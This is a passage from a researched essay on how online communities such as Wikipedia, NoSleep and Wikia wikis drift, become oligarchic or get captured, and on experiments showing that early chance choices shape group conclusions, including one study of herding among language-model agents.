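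A vote's result can also change because people leave. According to Steinsson, a proposal usually needs about two-thirds of the votes, from people who show that they know the rules. Suppose 60 out of 100 editors want to ban a newspaper as a source, and fail. If 15 of their 40 opponents then leave, the same 60 make up 71% of those remaining, and the ban passes. Steinsson thinks this is roughly how, in 2017, editors came to ban the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, as a source for statements of fact, after earlier discussions had failed to ban such sources. They banned 38 more sources over the next four years.

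Other explanations for the shift fit less well. Donald Trump's election and the Brexit vote in 2016 came long after it began. Members did not generally change their minds, since many in both camps voted the same way for years. Newcomers with different views are an unlikely cause, because experienced editors either trained them or drove them away.

It is harder to show that losing made people leave, because combative editors may be more likely both to lose arguments and to get banned, whichever side they are on. Farewell messages offer a little evidence that it did. In these messages, pro-fringe editors often complained of bias, hostility and the pointlessness of fighting a "cabal", while other editors gave different reasons for leaving.

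### Did Wikipedia's values improve?

Most readers will probably think the homeopathy article got better. Whether the community's values improved is a separate question. The winners had good reasons for their position, since mainstream science supported them on homeopathy and climate change, and they argued their case in public. But if Steinsson is right, they won largely because their opponents left or were banned, so the change fails the reasons test even if the winners were correct.

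The dispute was also partly about values. Research can show that a remedy doesn't work, but not whether an encyclopedia should state this as fact or report who believes what. The camp Steinsson calls pro-fringe also includes editors who were more conservative about American politics, where evidence often settles much less than in medicine.

The endorsement test has no clear result, because the earlier members disagree. Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other co-founder, drafted the neutrality rule. He meant it to cover a broad range of views and has condemned what it became. In *End decision-making by "consensus"*, he calls Wikipedia's idea of consensus "an institutional fiction" that lets some editors speak for everyone and sideline their opponents. Wales was relaxed about such changes, and said in 2006 that a community fills the term "with meaning over time". Many of the winners had also been there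 from the early years, so this was not newcomers displacing the founding generation.

Steinsson points to the Croatian edition, which had the same core rules but gave credence to false history and anti-gay rhetoric. This is weaker evidence against convergence than it seems, because a small group had taken control of the Croatian edition, so luck was not the only difference between the two editions.

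The mechanism itself does not favour the side that is right. It requires an ambiguous rule, two lasting camps, early victories that bring power, and members who can easily leave. With different rulings in 2005 and 2006, the same process might have driven out the editors who wanted articles to follow the scientific consensus. Steinsson says the outcome was not inevitable, or even likely, given Wikipedia's original design.

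It probably wasn't pure chance, however. Editors had to support what they wrote with published sources, which on scientific subjects favored the side with more and better research. This is the kind of weak, steady correction that limits drift in the random-walk model. Early luck would matter more on questions of value, where there is no such body of research. Unlike in a random walk, each step here also makes another in the same direction more likely, so an early mistake would tend to grow.

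### How NoSleep kept its norms

A community's norms may survive even a sudden flood of newcomers if experienced members can train them or drive them away. On Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, new university students joined every September and broke the unwritten rules until they learned them or left. But when the internet provider America Online gave all its customers access in the early 1990s, longtime members spoke of an "Eternal September" that had ruined Usenet.

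Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill (2016), in *Surviving an "Eternal September"*, studied NoSleep, a subreddit that came through a similar influx of new users. People post horror stories there, and commenters must act as if the stories are true, so even "nice story" breaks the rules. In May 2014, when NoSleep had about 240,000 subscribers, Reddit began to subscribe every new user to it automatically. The number of subscribers doubled in less than a month and later reached millions.

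In 12 interviews, members and moderators said the norm had survived, and their accounts suggest three reasons. The moderators were strict and coordinated their decisions in a private forum. Ordinary members voted down and reported comments that broke the illusion, so moderators didn't have to catch everything. Software also flagged likely violations, showed the rules in the empty comment box and limited each writer to one story a day.

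The rules became narrower. Stories had always had to be believable, and after the surge the moderators spelled this out by banning supernatural ones, such as stories about demons or vampires. The ban was easier for newcomers to follow, but it annoyed established writers who thought they could make a demon believable. One said he now contributed less. As on Wikipedia, people who disliked the new reading of a rule had a reason to leave, and the researchers managed to interview only one person who described himself as a former member.

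Other subreddits also coped well with a surge of newcomers. *Better When It Was Smaller?* (Lin, Salehi and colleagues, 2017) analysed 45 million comments from ten subreddits, including NoSleep, that Reddit had promoted to all new users in 2013 or 2014. The average comment score fell by about 0.35 points at first, but over the following year it was about 0.3 points higher than before the surge. Complaints about bad posts became slightly rarer, and the subreddits' language didn't become more like the rest of Reddit. Scores were higher in months when moderators deleted an unusually large share of comments.

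The language result is good evidence that these communities kept their character. The scores are less convincing, because newcomers vote too and may have liked what they found. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that older members' complaints may have gone unnoticed among so many newcomers.

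## Who gains control of an ageing community, and how is it captured?

NoSleep's moderators protected its norms by deleting comments and agreeing on their decisions in a private forum. Insiders can use the same methods to keep themselves in charge. In the early twentieth century, the German sociologist Robert Michels argued that political parties that claimed to be democratic became less so as they grew, and came to be ruled by a small, lasting group of insiders. He called this the iron law of oligarchy.

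According to Michels' law, a few leaders come to monopolise the running of an organisation as it grows. They then acquire interests of their own, above all in keeping the organisation going, and change its goals to serve those interests. If Michels was right, a community's values can change even though most of its members still want what they wanted before.

### Oligarchy on 683 wikis

Many scholars expected wikis to escape the iron law of oligarchy. Wiki software sets no limit on the number of administrators, and appointing another requires no extra resources. Shaw and Hill tested this expectation in *Laboratories of Oligarchy* (2014), using wikis hosted by Wikia (now Fandom). They started with 76,473 wikis founded before April 2010, which had a median of six contributors. They then took the 1% with the most contributors and dropped those with damaged records. The remaining 683 wikis had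 a median of 218 contributors and a median of seven administrators.

They followed each wiki week by week and measured three things as its number of registered contributors grew:

- whether the wiki appointed a new administrator that week
- how many edits administrators made to "project" pages, where members write rules and argue about what to delete
- how often administrators completely undid edits by experienced members, meaning people with at least five edits that had survived and no more than a quarter of their edits undone

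The last measure is a rough test of the second part of Michels' law. If an administrator undoes the work of someone who plainly isn't a vandal, the two want different things for the wiki.

All three measures moved toward oligarchy. Among wikis of the same age, with the same number of pages and administrators and the same weekly activity, one with ten times as many registered contributors had about 38% lower odds of appointing a new administrator in a given week. Its administrators made about 6% more edits to project pages, for the same total number of edits there, and undid about 11% more edits by experienced members. The coefficients in Shaw and Hill's models imply that these last two measures rise by 3% and 5% when the number of contributors grows about 2.7-fold, but in their text Shaw and Hill describe far larger effects, with the same rises for every 1% more contributors.

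The evidence is good that large wikis stop appointing administrators, but much weaker that administrators turn against other members. For a typical wiki, the second and third effects amounted to less than one edit a week, which Shaw and Hill concede members might not notice. An administrator who undoes a veteran's edit may also be right to do so. Shaw and Hill's example of a closed leadership is Seattle Wiki, a guide to the city, which appointed no administrators after late 2005 although its number of contributors kept growing until the data ended in 2010. Even there, administrators undid fewer edits by experienced members over time. A few wikis in the sample looked fairly democratic.

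An earlier study of Wikipedia itself reached a more hopeful conclusion. In *Governance, Organization, and Democracy on the Internet* (2009), the sociologist Piotr Konieczny traced how editors developed the policy that readers must be able to verify what an article says. He found many factors that prevented or slowed oligarchy. Both results can be true, because many people can help write a rule while few hold the power to block and delete. The number of active administrators, who hold that power on English Wikipedia, first fell below 500 in 2019 and was down to a record low of 411 by April 2026.

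### Newcomers who don't stay

Long-serving members also gain influence when nobody replaces the people who leave. English Wikipedia began to lose active editors after 2007. Aaron Halfaker and three colleagues concluded in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2013) that the cause was that far fewer newcomers were staying. During the years of rapid growth, editors had introduced stricter checks on new contributions, many of them partly automated. The checks caught vandals, but editors who used them also rejected more first edits by well-meaning newcomers, who then tended to give up. The written rules had also become harder to change, especially for newer editors.

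Nathan TeBlunthuis later joined Shaw and Hill to repeat as many of these tests as they could on hundreds of Wikia wikis. They found similar patterns, in which strict quality control seemed to put newcomers off and norms became harder to change as a wiki aged. Wikipedia's fame and size therefore can't fully explain these patterns.

This can happen without anyone planning it. Each rejected edit may well have been poor, and the editor who removed it may have been protecting readers. But a community that loses most of its newcomers also loses the people most likely to question its habits, especially if older members stop adapting, as they did on the beer-review sites. Decline isn't inevitable, as the subreddits that coped with a surge of new subscribers show, though commenting on a story is much easier than learning to write an encyclopedia article.

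### The powers that come with the software

In 2022 the media scholar Nathan Schneider blamed part of the problem on what he calls "implicit feudalism" in community software. He argued that most of this software encourages power to concentrate by giving special powers to a few accounts, such as those of administrators and moderators (summarised in Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023, *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*).

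On Reddit, for example, a subreddit's founder can remove the other moderators, but ordinary members cannot remove the founder. They can hold a vote on it, but the vote has no effect unless the founder respects it. Otherwise they can only put up with the founder or leave, and starting again elsewhere means losing the audience, the archive and often the name. The founder may have gained this position merely by being the first to think of the subject.

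On Wikipedia, users called bureaucrats can appoint administrators, so whoever controls that position controls who joins the leadership. But the software doesn't determine the result, since all editions use the same program and many still elect administrators and have rules for dismissing them. Kharazian and colleagues quote the legal scholar James Grimmelmann, who thinks that no redesign could remove the problem, because technical power depends on social power for its effect. A single administrator can block a critic, but administrators can keep blocking critics for ten years only if their colleagues don't reverse the blocks.

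### How a small group ran Croatian Wikipedia

The best-documented case of capture is the Croatian edition of Wikipedia, which a small group of administrators controlled from at least 2011 until 2020 and used to promote the views of the Croatian far right.

The edition opened in 2003. Its founders became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators took over. Interviewees told Kharazian and colleagues that this group's leader wanted to rule the site and cared more about keeping the group together than about writing an encyclopedia. For a time the leader was almost the only active bureaucrat, so new administrators got the job through personal connections.

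Another leading administrator then built a following on private channels, including Discord and Telegram, and installed friends as administrators. Two others became checkusers, who can see the internet addresses behind accounts and are supposed to use them to detect people posing as several users. A steward, an elected volunteer with powers across all Wikipedia editions, said that one of the two later fabricated this data. The group settled its positions in private, then presented them on the site as the community's view. Its members also used fake accounts to simulate support and rig administrator elections.

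Critics had little protection, because the edition had no written policy on when administrators could block someone. One administrator blocked an editor for pointing out the site's far-right bias, citing a rule against hate speech. Another editor's additions on gay and transgender subjects were repeatedly removed over small points of language and style. Many people stopped editing.

The best-known result was the article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by the Ustaše, the Croatian fascists who governed a Nazi puppet state from 1941 to 1945. Their regime murdered hundreds of thousands of Serbs, Jews, Roma and political opponents. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called Jasenovac a concentration and extermination camp. Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave deniers' low estimates of the number of victims the same weight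 as historians' figures. According to The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*, other articles used far-right news sites to denigrate liberal politicians and suggested that propaganda had tricked Croatians into joining the European Union.

Al Jazeera's *Are Croat nationalists pushing a political agenda on Wikipedia?* quotes investigators who found that the administrators thought the edition existed for the Croatian nation-state and should reflect patriotic, conservative views, so they probably didn't see this as sabotage. The the project's values had changed as well as its facts. This closely matches the second part of Michels' law, since a few leaders had replaced the project's purpose with their own. It was still a capture, even if they were sincere, because they got their way by blocking people who disagreed.

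### Ten years of complaints

Editors began to complain about the administrators in about 2007, and newspapers in Croatia and abroad covered the story from 2010. In 2013 editors brought the matter to Meta-Wiki, a site where people from all the editions discuss shared problems, but the discussion didn't end the group's control. Milekić (2018), in *Croatian-language Wikipedia*, still described the edition as an incubator of right-wing radicalism. The editor GregorB opened another request for serious action in October 2019, and Smallbones and Bri (2019), in *December discussions around the wiki*, listed it as still active two months later.

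In November 2020 editors from across Wikipedia's projects banned Croatian Wikipedia's leading administrator from all of them. *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021), an article in the editors' newspaper, The Signpost, quotes one editor who took part in the ban partly because of the whitewashing of history and partly because of the "draconian crackdowns on dissent". The editor also said the administrator had run many fake accounts. Other members of the group lost their powers around the same time.

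It took so long partly because Wikipedia's editions govern themselves. Complaints made on the Croatian site went to the same people they were about. There were enough editors elsewhere to help, but most of them probably couldn't read the disputed articles and were reluctant to overrule another edition. Jan Eissfeldt, the Wikimedia Foundation's head of trust and safety, told Smallbones that the Foundation had not adequately understood some of the risks.

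The Foundation published its assessment in June 2021. An outside expert, anonymous for safety, had started work on it that February, after the ban. The expert concluded that an organised group with a shared ideology had taken over the edition's institutions, and compared this to state capture, in which private interests take control of a government's institutions. The assessment recommended that Croatian editors rebuild the edition's governance, choose administrators jointly with the neighbouring editions and consider merging with the Serbo-Croatian edition. It also warned that the banned administrators might return under new names.

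Replying to readers of the article, Smallbones credited the recovery to volunteers, who had spent ten years trying with little help from the Foundation. The main removals came before the assessment, which supports this. But the volunteers succeeded only when they took the case somewhere the Croatian administrators couldn't block them, after editors inside the community had objected for over a decade and failed. Participants in a deliberation that included all of humanity would have no outside community to appeal to.

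The edition improved fairly quickly once the group had gone. Some disaffected editors came back and began rewriting articles. By July 2022 the edition had basic rules on how administrators should behave, though a policy on blocking was still only a proposal that October. One editor told Kharazian and colleagues that the new administrators welcomed an article about minority languages in Croatia that would have been impossible to write before. A newer administrator said that fighting vandalism took a lot of time that could have gone to other work, such as developing rules.

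### Why didn't the Serbian edition go the same way?

Serbian Wikipedia opened in the same month as the Croatian edition and uses the same software, and its readers can largely understand both editions. It also had nationalist editors, but no small group seemed to have taken it over. To find out why, Kharazian and colleagues compared four editions, which had these average monthly numbers of editors and readers since 2016.

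| Edition | Articles | Active editors | Devices used by readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 662,000 | 318 | 4 million |
| Croatian | 213,000 | 181 | 4 million |
| Bosnian | 90,000 | 44 | 1 million |
| Serbo-Croatian | 457,000 | 40 | 2 million |

The Serbian edition had about 75% more active editors than the Croatian one. Much of this gap exists because Serbian has more speakers. There were about 44 active editors per million native speakers of Serbian and 37 per million speakers of Croatian. The capture may explain some of the remaining difference, because the Croatian administrators drove people away.

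Kharazian and colleagues propose that capture becomes likely when a community is a valuable target, its leadership is closed to outsiders early on, and it runs on personal relationships instead of formal rules.

A community is valuable to a nationalist group if it has many readers and national stories matter to them. The Croatian and Serbian editions of Wikipedia met both conditions. The Bosnian edition had far fewer readers. Most people never came across the Serbo-Croatian edition, and many of its editors had grown tired of nationalist disputes elsewhere. One Serbian editor described it as a place for "outcasts". These differences may explain why nobody captured the Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions, but they don't explain why the Croatian edition was captured and the Serbian one wasn't.

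Openness is said to explain part of that difference. A founder of Serbian Wikipedia recalled that anyone who stayed and edited for a month could become an administrator, and anyone who stayed for two could become a bureaucrat. Such easy promotion could have let in a hostile group, but it also kept any single circle from controlling appointments and gave the edition plenty of people to deal with trouble. One member estimated that they were split about evenly between liberals and right-wingers, so each side had allies with the power to undo the other's abuses. In Croatia, where one circle handed out the positions, administrators who abused their powers had little to fear from colleagues.

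Formal rules made it easier to hold administrators to account. The Serbian edition had a detailed blocking policy and a procedure for dismissing administrators. Only people with accounts at least three months old and enough recent edits could vote, which makes it much harder to win an election with new fake accounts. As late as June 2021, the Croatian page on administrators had no procedure for removing one. A Croatian editor compared the administrators to medieval lords and the other members to serfs, which is very close to Schneider's description.

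Serbian editors also had a formal organisation outside the website. Wikimedia Serbia, a registered charity, ran education projects and partnered with other institutions. It generally didn't decide the content of articles, but it brought in people with other skills and made outsiders more likely to notice a takeover.

These conditions are plausible partly because each one makes the next easier to exploit. If friends choose the administrators, the administrators have little reason to write rules against abuse, and without such rules they can drive out members who might have demanded a more open way of choosing them. In the model that Kharazian and colleagues draw from this, a valuable edition is at the highest risk if it has a closed leadership and few formal rules, and at low risk if it has an open leadership and strong rules. Editions with only one of these protections fall in between.

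### What 15 interviews can establish

The evidence for this explanation is mostly what 15 people recalled in interviews in 2022. Five mainly edited the Croatian edition, four the Serbian and one the English, while the other five worked across editions or for the Foundation. None of the researchers spoke the local languages fluently, so they conducted the interviews in English and used machine translation to check the accounts against discussions on the sites. They also contacted two former administrators who were said to have played key roles in the capture, but neither replied.

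Interviews are good evidence about how the capture worked. Several people independently described the private channels, the arbitrary blocks and the personal appointments, and some of this also appears in the edition's records. The interviews are much weaker evidence about why it happened there and not in Serbia. Everyone already knew which edition had failed, and people who know an outcome tend to remember the events that seem to lead to it. A founder of the edition that did well described the generous early appointments, and also supplied part of the account of what went wrong in the other.

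With only two cases, the study also can't separate the effects of the conditions. The Serbian edition had both an open leadership and stronger rules, so either might have been enough to protect it, or neither. The study includes no large edition that was open but informal, or closed but rule-bound, so the model's account of these mixed cases is conjecture. The Croatian edition's lack of rules may also have been more a result of the capture than a cause, since the group in charge had good reason not to write them.

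Complaints about other editions offer some support. Editors on the Azerbaijani edition reported similar abuses, including unfair blocks, fake accounts, decisions made on WhatsApp and Facebook, and articles that distorted the history of the Armenian genocide. Their case closed in 2019 with the removal of one administrator, though a steward acknowledged that deeper problems remained. The Japanese, Chechen and Hindi editions have drawn comparable complaints. However, these are mostly editors' accusations, and nobody has compared such editions with others that had the same weaknesses but were not captured.

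The Chinese edition fits the explanation less well. Hong Kong Free Press' *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (2021) reported that in September 2021 the Foundation acted against members of an unrecognised group of almost 300 mainland users. The Foundation cited the "infiltration" of positions that gave access to users' personal information, and earlier reports had described campaigns outside the site to get mainland administrators elected. This group seems to have gained influence through elections and formal positions, whereas the Croatian group relied on personal ties. The Chinese government had also blocked Wikipedia, so editors faced a kind of political pressure that the Croatian ones did not.

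In *Croatian takeover was enabled by "lack of bureaucratic openness"*, Bri and Bayer criticised Kharazian and colleagues for giving the Chinese case too little attention. Chinese editors decided early to share one edition across mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, with software to convert between scripts and a policy against writing from one region's viewpoint. Bri and Bayer wondered whether a similar arrangement might have kept Croats and Serbs working together. It might have, but the 2021 bans suggest that a shared edition and a good policy don't rule out an organised takeover.

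The Serbian success also looks less certain than it did. One reader of Bri and Bayer's review called the comparison "hysterical" because they thought Serbian Wikipedia had not escaped capture at all. In 2024 and 2025, Serbian magazines published investigations that accused the edition of nationalist and pro-government bias. On 30 March 2026, the Foundation banned at least six Serbian editors from all its projects. *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026) reports that the Foundation gave no public explanation. It lists three of the six as administrators, two of whom were also bureaucrats.

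This could mean that a group had captured the Serbian edition after all, later and less visibly than the Croatian one. If so, early openness and formal rules only delayed capture. By then the edition had only about ten active administrators for more than 700,000 articles, so its leadership was no longer as broad as its founder had intended. But an experienced Serbian editor told Bluerasberry and colleagues that the six had no obvious connection and included both supporters and opponents of the government. That doesn't sound like the Croatian group. Three other administrators asked to give up their powers soon afterwards.

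Konieczny, whose study had been optimistic about Wikipedia, was among the readers who objected to the secrecy, asking how anyone could discuss the bans when "the court gives us no rationale". Another reader replied that the Foundation had published its Croatian assessment months after the ban there, so an explanation might still come. The objection is sound either way. An outside body can rescue a captured community, but until it gives reasons, the members can't tell whether it is rescuing the community or taking it over.

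### Is English Wikipedia captured?

Critics of English Wikipedia say that a faction has taken it over too. The argument became much more heated on 22 June 2026, when Wikipedia's editors banned Larry Sanger, the co-founder who drafted its neutrality rule. The Signpost (2026) reports that they accused him of canvassing, or recruiting outsiders to sway a discussion. He had asked some 90,000 followers on X to support a proposed group of editors called WikiProject Intellectual Diversity.

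The administrator who closed the discussion found a "clear consensus" that Sanger had canvassed and was not there to help build the encyclopedia. Many editors also thought Sanger was calling for the exposure of anonymous editors' identities. Some participants preferred to bar Sanger only from policy debates or certain subjects, but they didn't win enough support. An administrator imposed the ban before the required 72 hours of discussion had passed, so it had to be lifted and then imposed again about ten hours later.

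The next day, the *New York Post*'s editorial board wrote that factions of fanatical editors, "possibly state-sponsored", had taken control, especially of articles on Israel and its war against Hamas. Sanger complained more about procedure. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for Canvassing*, he called the discussion a "kangaroo court" with no formal charges, no designated prosecutor and no separation between prosecutor and judge.

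Jake Orlowitz, a contributor to a book on Wikipedia's first 20 years, takes a more sympathetic view of the community. In an essay that The Signpost quotes, he describes a conflict as old as the site. Sanger wanted experts to have authority, most editors didn't want anyone's credentials to settle an argument, and the editors won "partly by outlasting him". On this account, the same people who now look to Sanger like a mob have held much the same principle since 2001, so a community's rejection of its founder's view isn't enough to show that it has been captured.

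The ban is poor evidence for either side, because a captured community would ban a prominent critic, but a healthy one might also ban a prominent member who broke its rules. The clear consensus doesn't settle the question either, because the Croatian administrators could also point to agreement among the people they hadn't blocked. Anyone who thinks the articles on Israel are biased will find the charge of capture more convincing, so a useful test can't depend on first deciding whose articles are right.

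One test of capture is whether the people in charge can lose disputes or their positions. English Wikipedia has written procedures for reversing an administrator's decision and for removing the administrator. Its Arbitration Committee has barred editors on both sides from articles about Israel and the Palestinians, in one recent case on a divided vote. A faction that fully controlled the site would probably not let its allies be barred. Critics can fairly reply that the committee acts slowly, so articles may stay biased for years.

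Another test is whether a group makes its decisions openly. Anyone can read the discussion about Sanger and the reasons for the decision, whereas the Croatian group made its decisions on private channels. The test fails when a group coordinates well in private, because its public record will look normal. Investigators found the Croatian group's fake accounts only after people outside its control began to look.

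Comparing articles across language editions also helps, as people did with Jasenovac. That comparison was unusually easy because historians broadly agree about what the camp was. Editions often differ without anyone having captured them. According to Kharazian and colleagues, a study of articles on the 1995 killings at Srebrenica found that the Dutch edition referred to the "fall" of the town, the English to a massacre and the Bosnian to genocide. A difference between editions is much weaker evidence of capture when the subject is a current war, because reliable sources still disagree about a great deal.

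Judged by these tests, English Wikipedia as a whole looks very different from the Croatian edition in 2015. The narrower charge that small groups of committed editors dominate some bitterly disputed subjects is harder to dismiss. They could do this without a secret plan. In Steinsson's account of the neutrality rule, one camp won largely because its opponents gave up or broke the rules and got banned. In an opinion piece reprinted by The Signpost, Lodewijk describes how the same few people come to decide everything, so that each proposal is a criticism of something they built and each newcomer who objects seems unfriendly. Lodewijk doesn't think they argue badly, and cites research that found their discussions firmly based on arguments and shared principles.

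That is closer to oligarchy than to capture, because nobody has taken over the institutions to use them for a different purpose. The two probably feel much the same to someone who has just lost an argument to long-standing members. Records of past disputes could help distinguish them. A researcher could collect cases in which editors recruited outside allies, ask people who don't know which side each editor was on to rate how serious each offence was, and then compare the penalties. If editors on the dominant side received lighter penalties for the same conduct, critics would have evidence of capture that didn't depend on anyone's views on Israel.

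## Would the same community reach the same conclusions if it started again?

If English Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee had ruled differently in 2005 and 2006, the site's editors might have ended up with a different idea of neutrality, but nobody can rerun history to check. A long deliberation would have the same problem. Suppose humanity debates for a thousand years and agrees on a set of values. If the same people, starting again with the same evidence, would have agreed on very different values, the result owes much to accident, and an AI that acts on it is relying partly on luck. Path dependence is the term for this influence of early, often accidental, events on a final outcome.

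Agreement within a group doesn't rule out that chance shaped its conclusions. In the random-walk model, members stay close together however far their shared view drifts. Yudkowsky was willing to accept different endpoints, but people who have seen only one can't tell how much chance affected it. The direct test is to start several equivalent groups, keep them apart, and compare their conclusions. Sociologists have run this kind of test with songs and political opinions.

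### Eight versions of one music chart

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website with 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants, mostly from a website for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download the songs. The site randomly assigned each person to one of nine "worlds". In the independent world, people saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the other eight, they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, so these eight worlds differed at first only by chance.

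The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, the eight worlds listed them in one column with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore.

Salganik and colleagues measured unpredictability by comparing each song's share of downloads between worlds and averaging the differences over all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs. A song with 10% of the downloads in one world and 2% in another differs by 8 points for that pair. For comparison, they repeatedly split the independent world's visitors into two random halves. The eight worlds differed from one another more than these halves did, and they differed even more when the site ranked the songs. Downloads were also more concentrated on a few hits. The songs that people liked best when choosing independently rarely did badly, and the songs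 they liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

The differences build up in small steps. People don't want to try all 48 songs, so they sample a few. In one world, several early visitors happen to try a middling song, like it and download it. Its count reaches 5 while a better song is still at 1. The next visitors are more likely to try the song with 5 downloads, and some of them download it too, which widens the gap. In another world, the first visitors happen to try the better song, and it gets the early lead instead.

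None of these people needs to be foolish or dishonest. But Salganik and colleagues point out that the more people know about one another's choices, the more they seem to agree, so success looks predictable in retrospect. Social influence can increase agreement within each world while making the worlds less alike.

### The worlds began to correct themselves

These differences might not have lasted. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared each half's song ranking with the independent world's. The later ranking was closer in 15 of the 16 worlds. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78 in the first experiment and from 0.57 to 0.66 in the second. Random samples of independent choices would have given correlations of 0.79 and 0.75, so by the end the rankings had almost fully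 corrected in the first experiment but only partly in the second.

An option's early lead shrinks if people only partly follow the crowd. In van de Rijt's example, 15% of people would choose option A if left alone, but by chance 95% of the first group choose it. If later groups choose A at a rate halfway between 15% and the share they see, 55% of the second group choose it. With groups of equal size, A's total share is then 75%, so the third group chooses A less often still, and the share keeps falling toward 15%.

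Van de Rijt also ran a longer experiment with seven choices between two options, such as two pieces of art or two election candidates. For each choice, one world had about 3,500 participants and started with the less popular option falsely ahead by roughly 110 votes to 10. The more popular option overtook it in all seven cases.

This is the best evidence of convergence in these studies, and it counts against the idea that early accidents usually decide everything. But "quality" here means only what most people choose on their own. If most members of a society privately share a prejudice, the same process would restore the prejudice after any accidental departure from it.

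### Which party ends up on which side

The results for political opinions were less reassuring. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, recruited 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans for two experiments with ten worlds each. The 20 statements were about issues on which people had few settled views, such as robot lawyers and licensed jurors. In eight of the ten worlds, a statement appeared in blue if Democrats had so far been more likely to agree with it, and in red if Republicans had. In the other two, participants saw nothing about earlier answers.

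In the first experiment, a survey of 2,271 people, this information more than doubled the gap between the parties. Among people who identified strongly with a party, the average gap in agreement was 29 percentage points with the information and about 10 without it. But on 13 of the 20 issues, the party more likely to agree varied from world to world. For example, in one world most Democrats agreed with a statement about students' character and most Republicans disagreed, while in four others the parties took the opposite sides.

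The first ten people to answer strongly influenced the result. Their party split correlated at 0.67 with the split among everyone who came later. The split in the independent worlds had a weaker correlation with the later split. Macy and colleagues give that correlation as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another (0.18 is about the square of 0.43, which may explain the discrepancy). They also compared the first, middle and last thirds of participants and found no sign that the worlds were converging, though they couldn't rule out convergence in a longer experiment.

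The second experiment, with 2,310 people, added two tasks. Before giving their own opinions, participants picked the most likely reason for their party's position and predicted which party would agree more, with a chance to win $100. Macy and colleagues expected the tasks to strengthen social influence, but they weakened it. Opinions in the independent worlds now predicted the outcome better (a correlation of 0.69) than those of the first ten people did (0.42). The researchers think the tasks drew attention to the issue and away from what others had said. If so, even a brief prompt to think about an issue can make the result depend less on chance. However, participants were explaining a party's position rather than judging whether it was right.

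It is harder to show that real party positions began this way. Jansson suggests climate policy as a possible case in *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026). Margaret Thatcher, a Conservative prime minister, voiced strong concern about climate change, yet support for climate policy later became associated with the left. But Jansson notes that regulation and carbon pricing may have suited left-wing programmes better from the start, so the outcome may not have been luck.

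### When does an accidental lead last?

Van de Rijt and three colleagues have since explained why some of these experiments corrected themselves and others didn't. In *The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), they consider people choosing one after another between options A and B, where B is inherently more appealing. Two quantities matter:

- d is the difference in appeal, meaning how much more often people choose B than A when the two are equally popular.
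- M is the jump in A's chance of being chosen when A goes from just behind to just ahead.

If M is greater than d, an accidental lead for A can last forever.

Suppose 45% of people choose A when the options are level, so d is 10 points. Suppose also that 55% choose A when it is ahead by any amount, and 35% when it is behind, so M is 20 points. If A gets ahead by luck, most newcomers choose it, which tends to keep it ahead. If those last two figures were 47% and 43%, M would be only 4 points. Most newcomers would then choose B even when A was ahead, and A would eventually lose its lead.

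We can also work out how often the worse option wins in the first case. When A is one vote ahead, the chance that B ever catches up is 45/55, or 82%, so A has an 18% chance of never losing its lead. When B is one vote ahead, A catches up with a chance of 35/65, or 54%, so B has a 46% chance of staying ahead for good. Starting level, and allowing for any number of ties, A wins permanently with probability

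(0.45 × 0.18) / (0.45 × 0.18 + 0.55 × 0.46) ≈ 0.24

About a quarter of otherwise identical communities would settle, by a stable majority of about 55% to 45%, on the option their members find less appealing.

Gelastopoulos and colleagues checked the rule on 57 questions from three experiments, including van de Rijt's and Macy's. Where M was greater than d, the less appealing option finished ahead in at least one world for 28 of 29 questions. Where M was not greater than d, this happened for only 5 of 26. The other two questions had too little data. The team mostly used the same data to estimate M and to check the outcomes, which makes the rule look better than it is. When they used separate data, the support was moderate.

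The display in Macy's experiment made it easier for chance outcomes to last, because the colour of a statement, red or blue, showed which party was ahead but not by how much. A few dissenters couldn't weaken the signal unless they changed the colour. Something similar probably happens when a wiki records a decision as "consensus" and later editors see which side won but not how narrowly.

The jump was especially large for geometry questions, which required expertise, and smaller for matters of taste. People seem to follow a majority more when they doubt their own judgment. Difficult moral questions may therefore be among the worst cases, because people are often unsure about them and the options can be closely balanced, but nobody has tested this.

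AI systems can be more prone to these cascades than people. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the music experiment with 168,480 agents running on 13 language models. The agents chose songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Seeing earlier agents' recommendations moved their choices away from independent ones about nine times as much as it had for people when songs were in random order, and four times as much when songs were ranked by popularity. With ranked songs, later choices were on average no closer to the independent ones than earlier choices were.

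More capable models followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when the songs were ranked. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better, but none of them was among the 13 tested. Hashemi and colleagues caution that the human participants had listened to different songs and downloaded them, so the two experiments aren't a controlled comparison.

### One early vote, and one determined minority

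The same kind of influence operates on real forums. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) worked with a news site similar to Reddit, where users vote on each other's comments. Over five months, they randomly gave 101,281 comments a first vote up or down. The next person to see a comment with the extra up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up, according to MIT News, and the comment's final rating was 25% higher on average.

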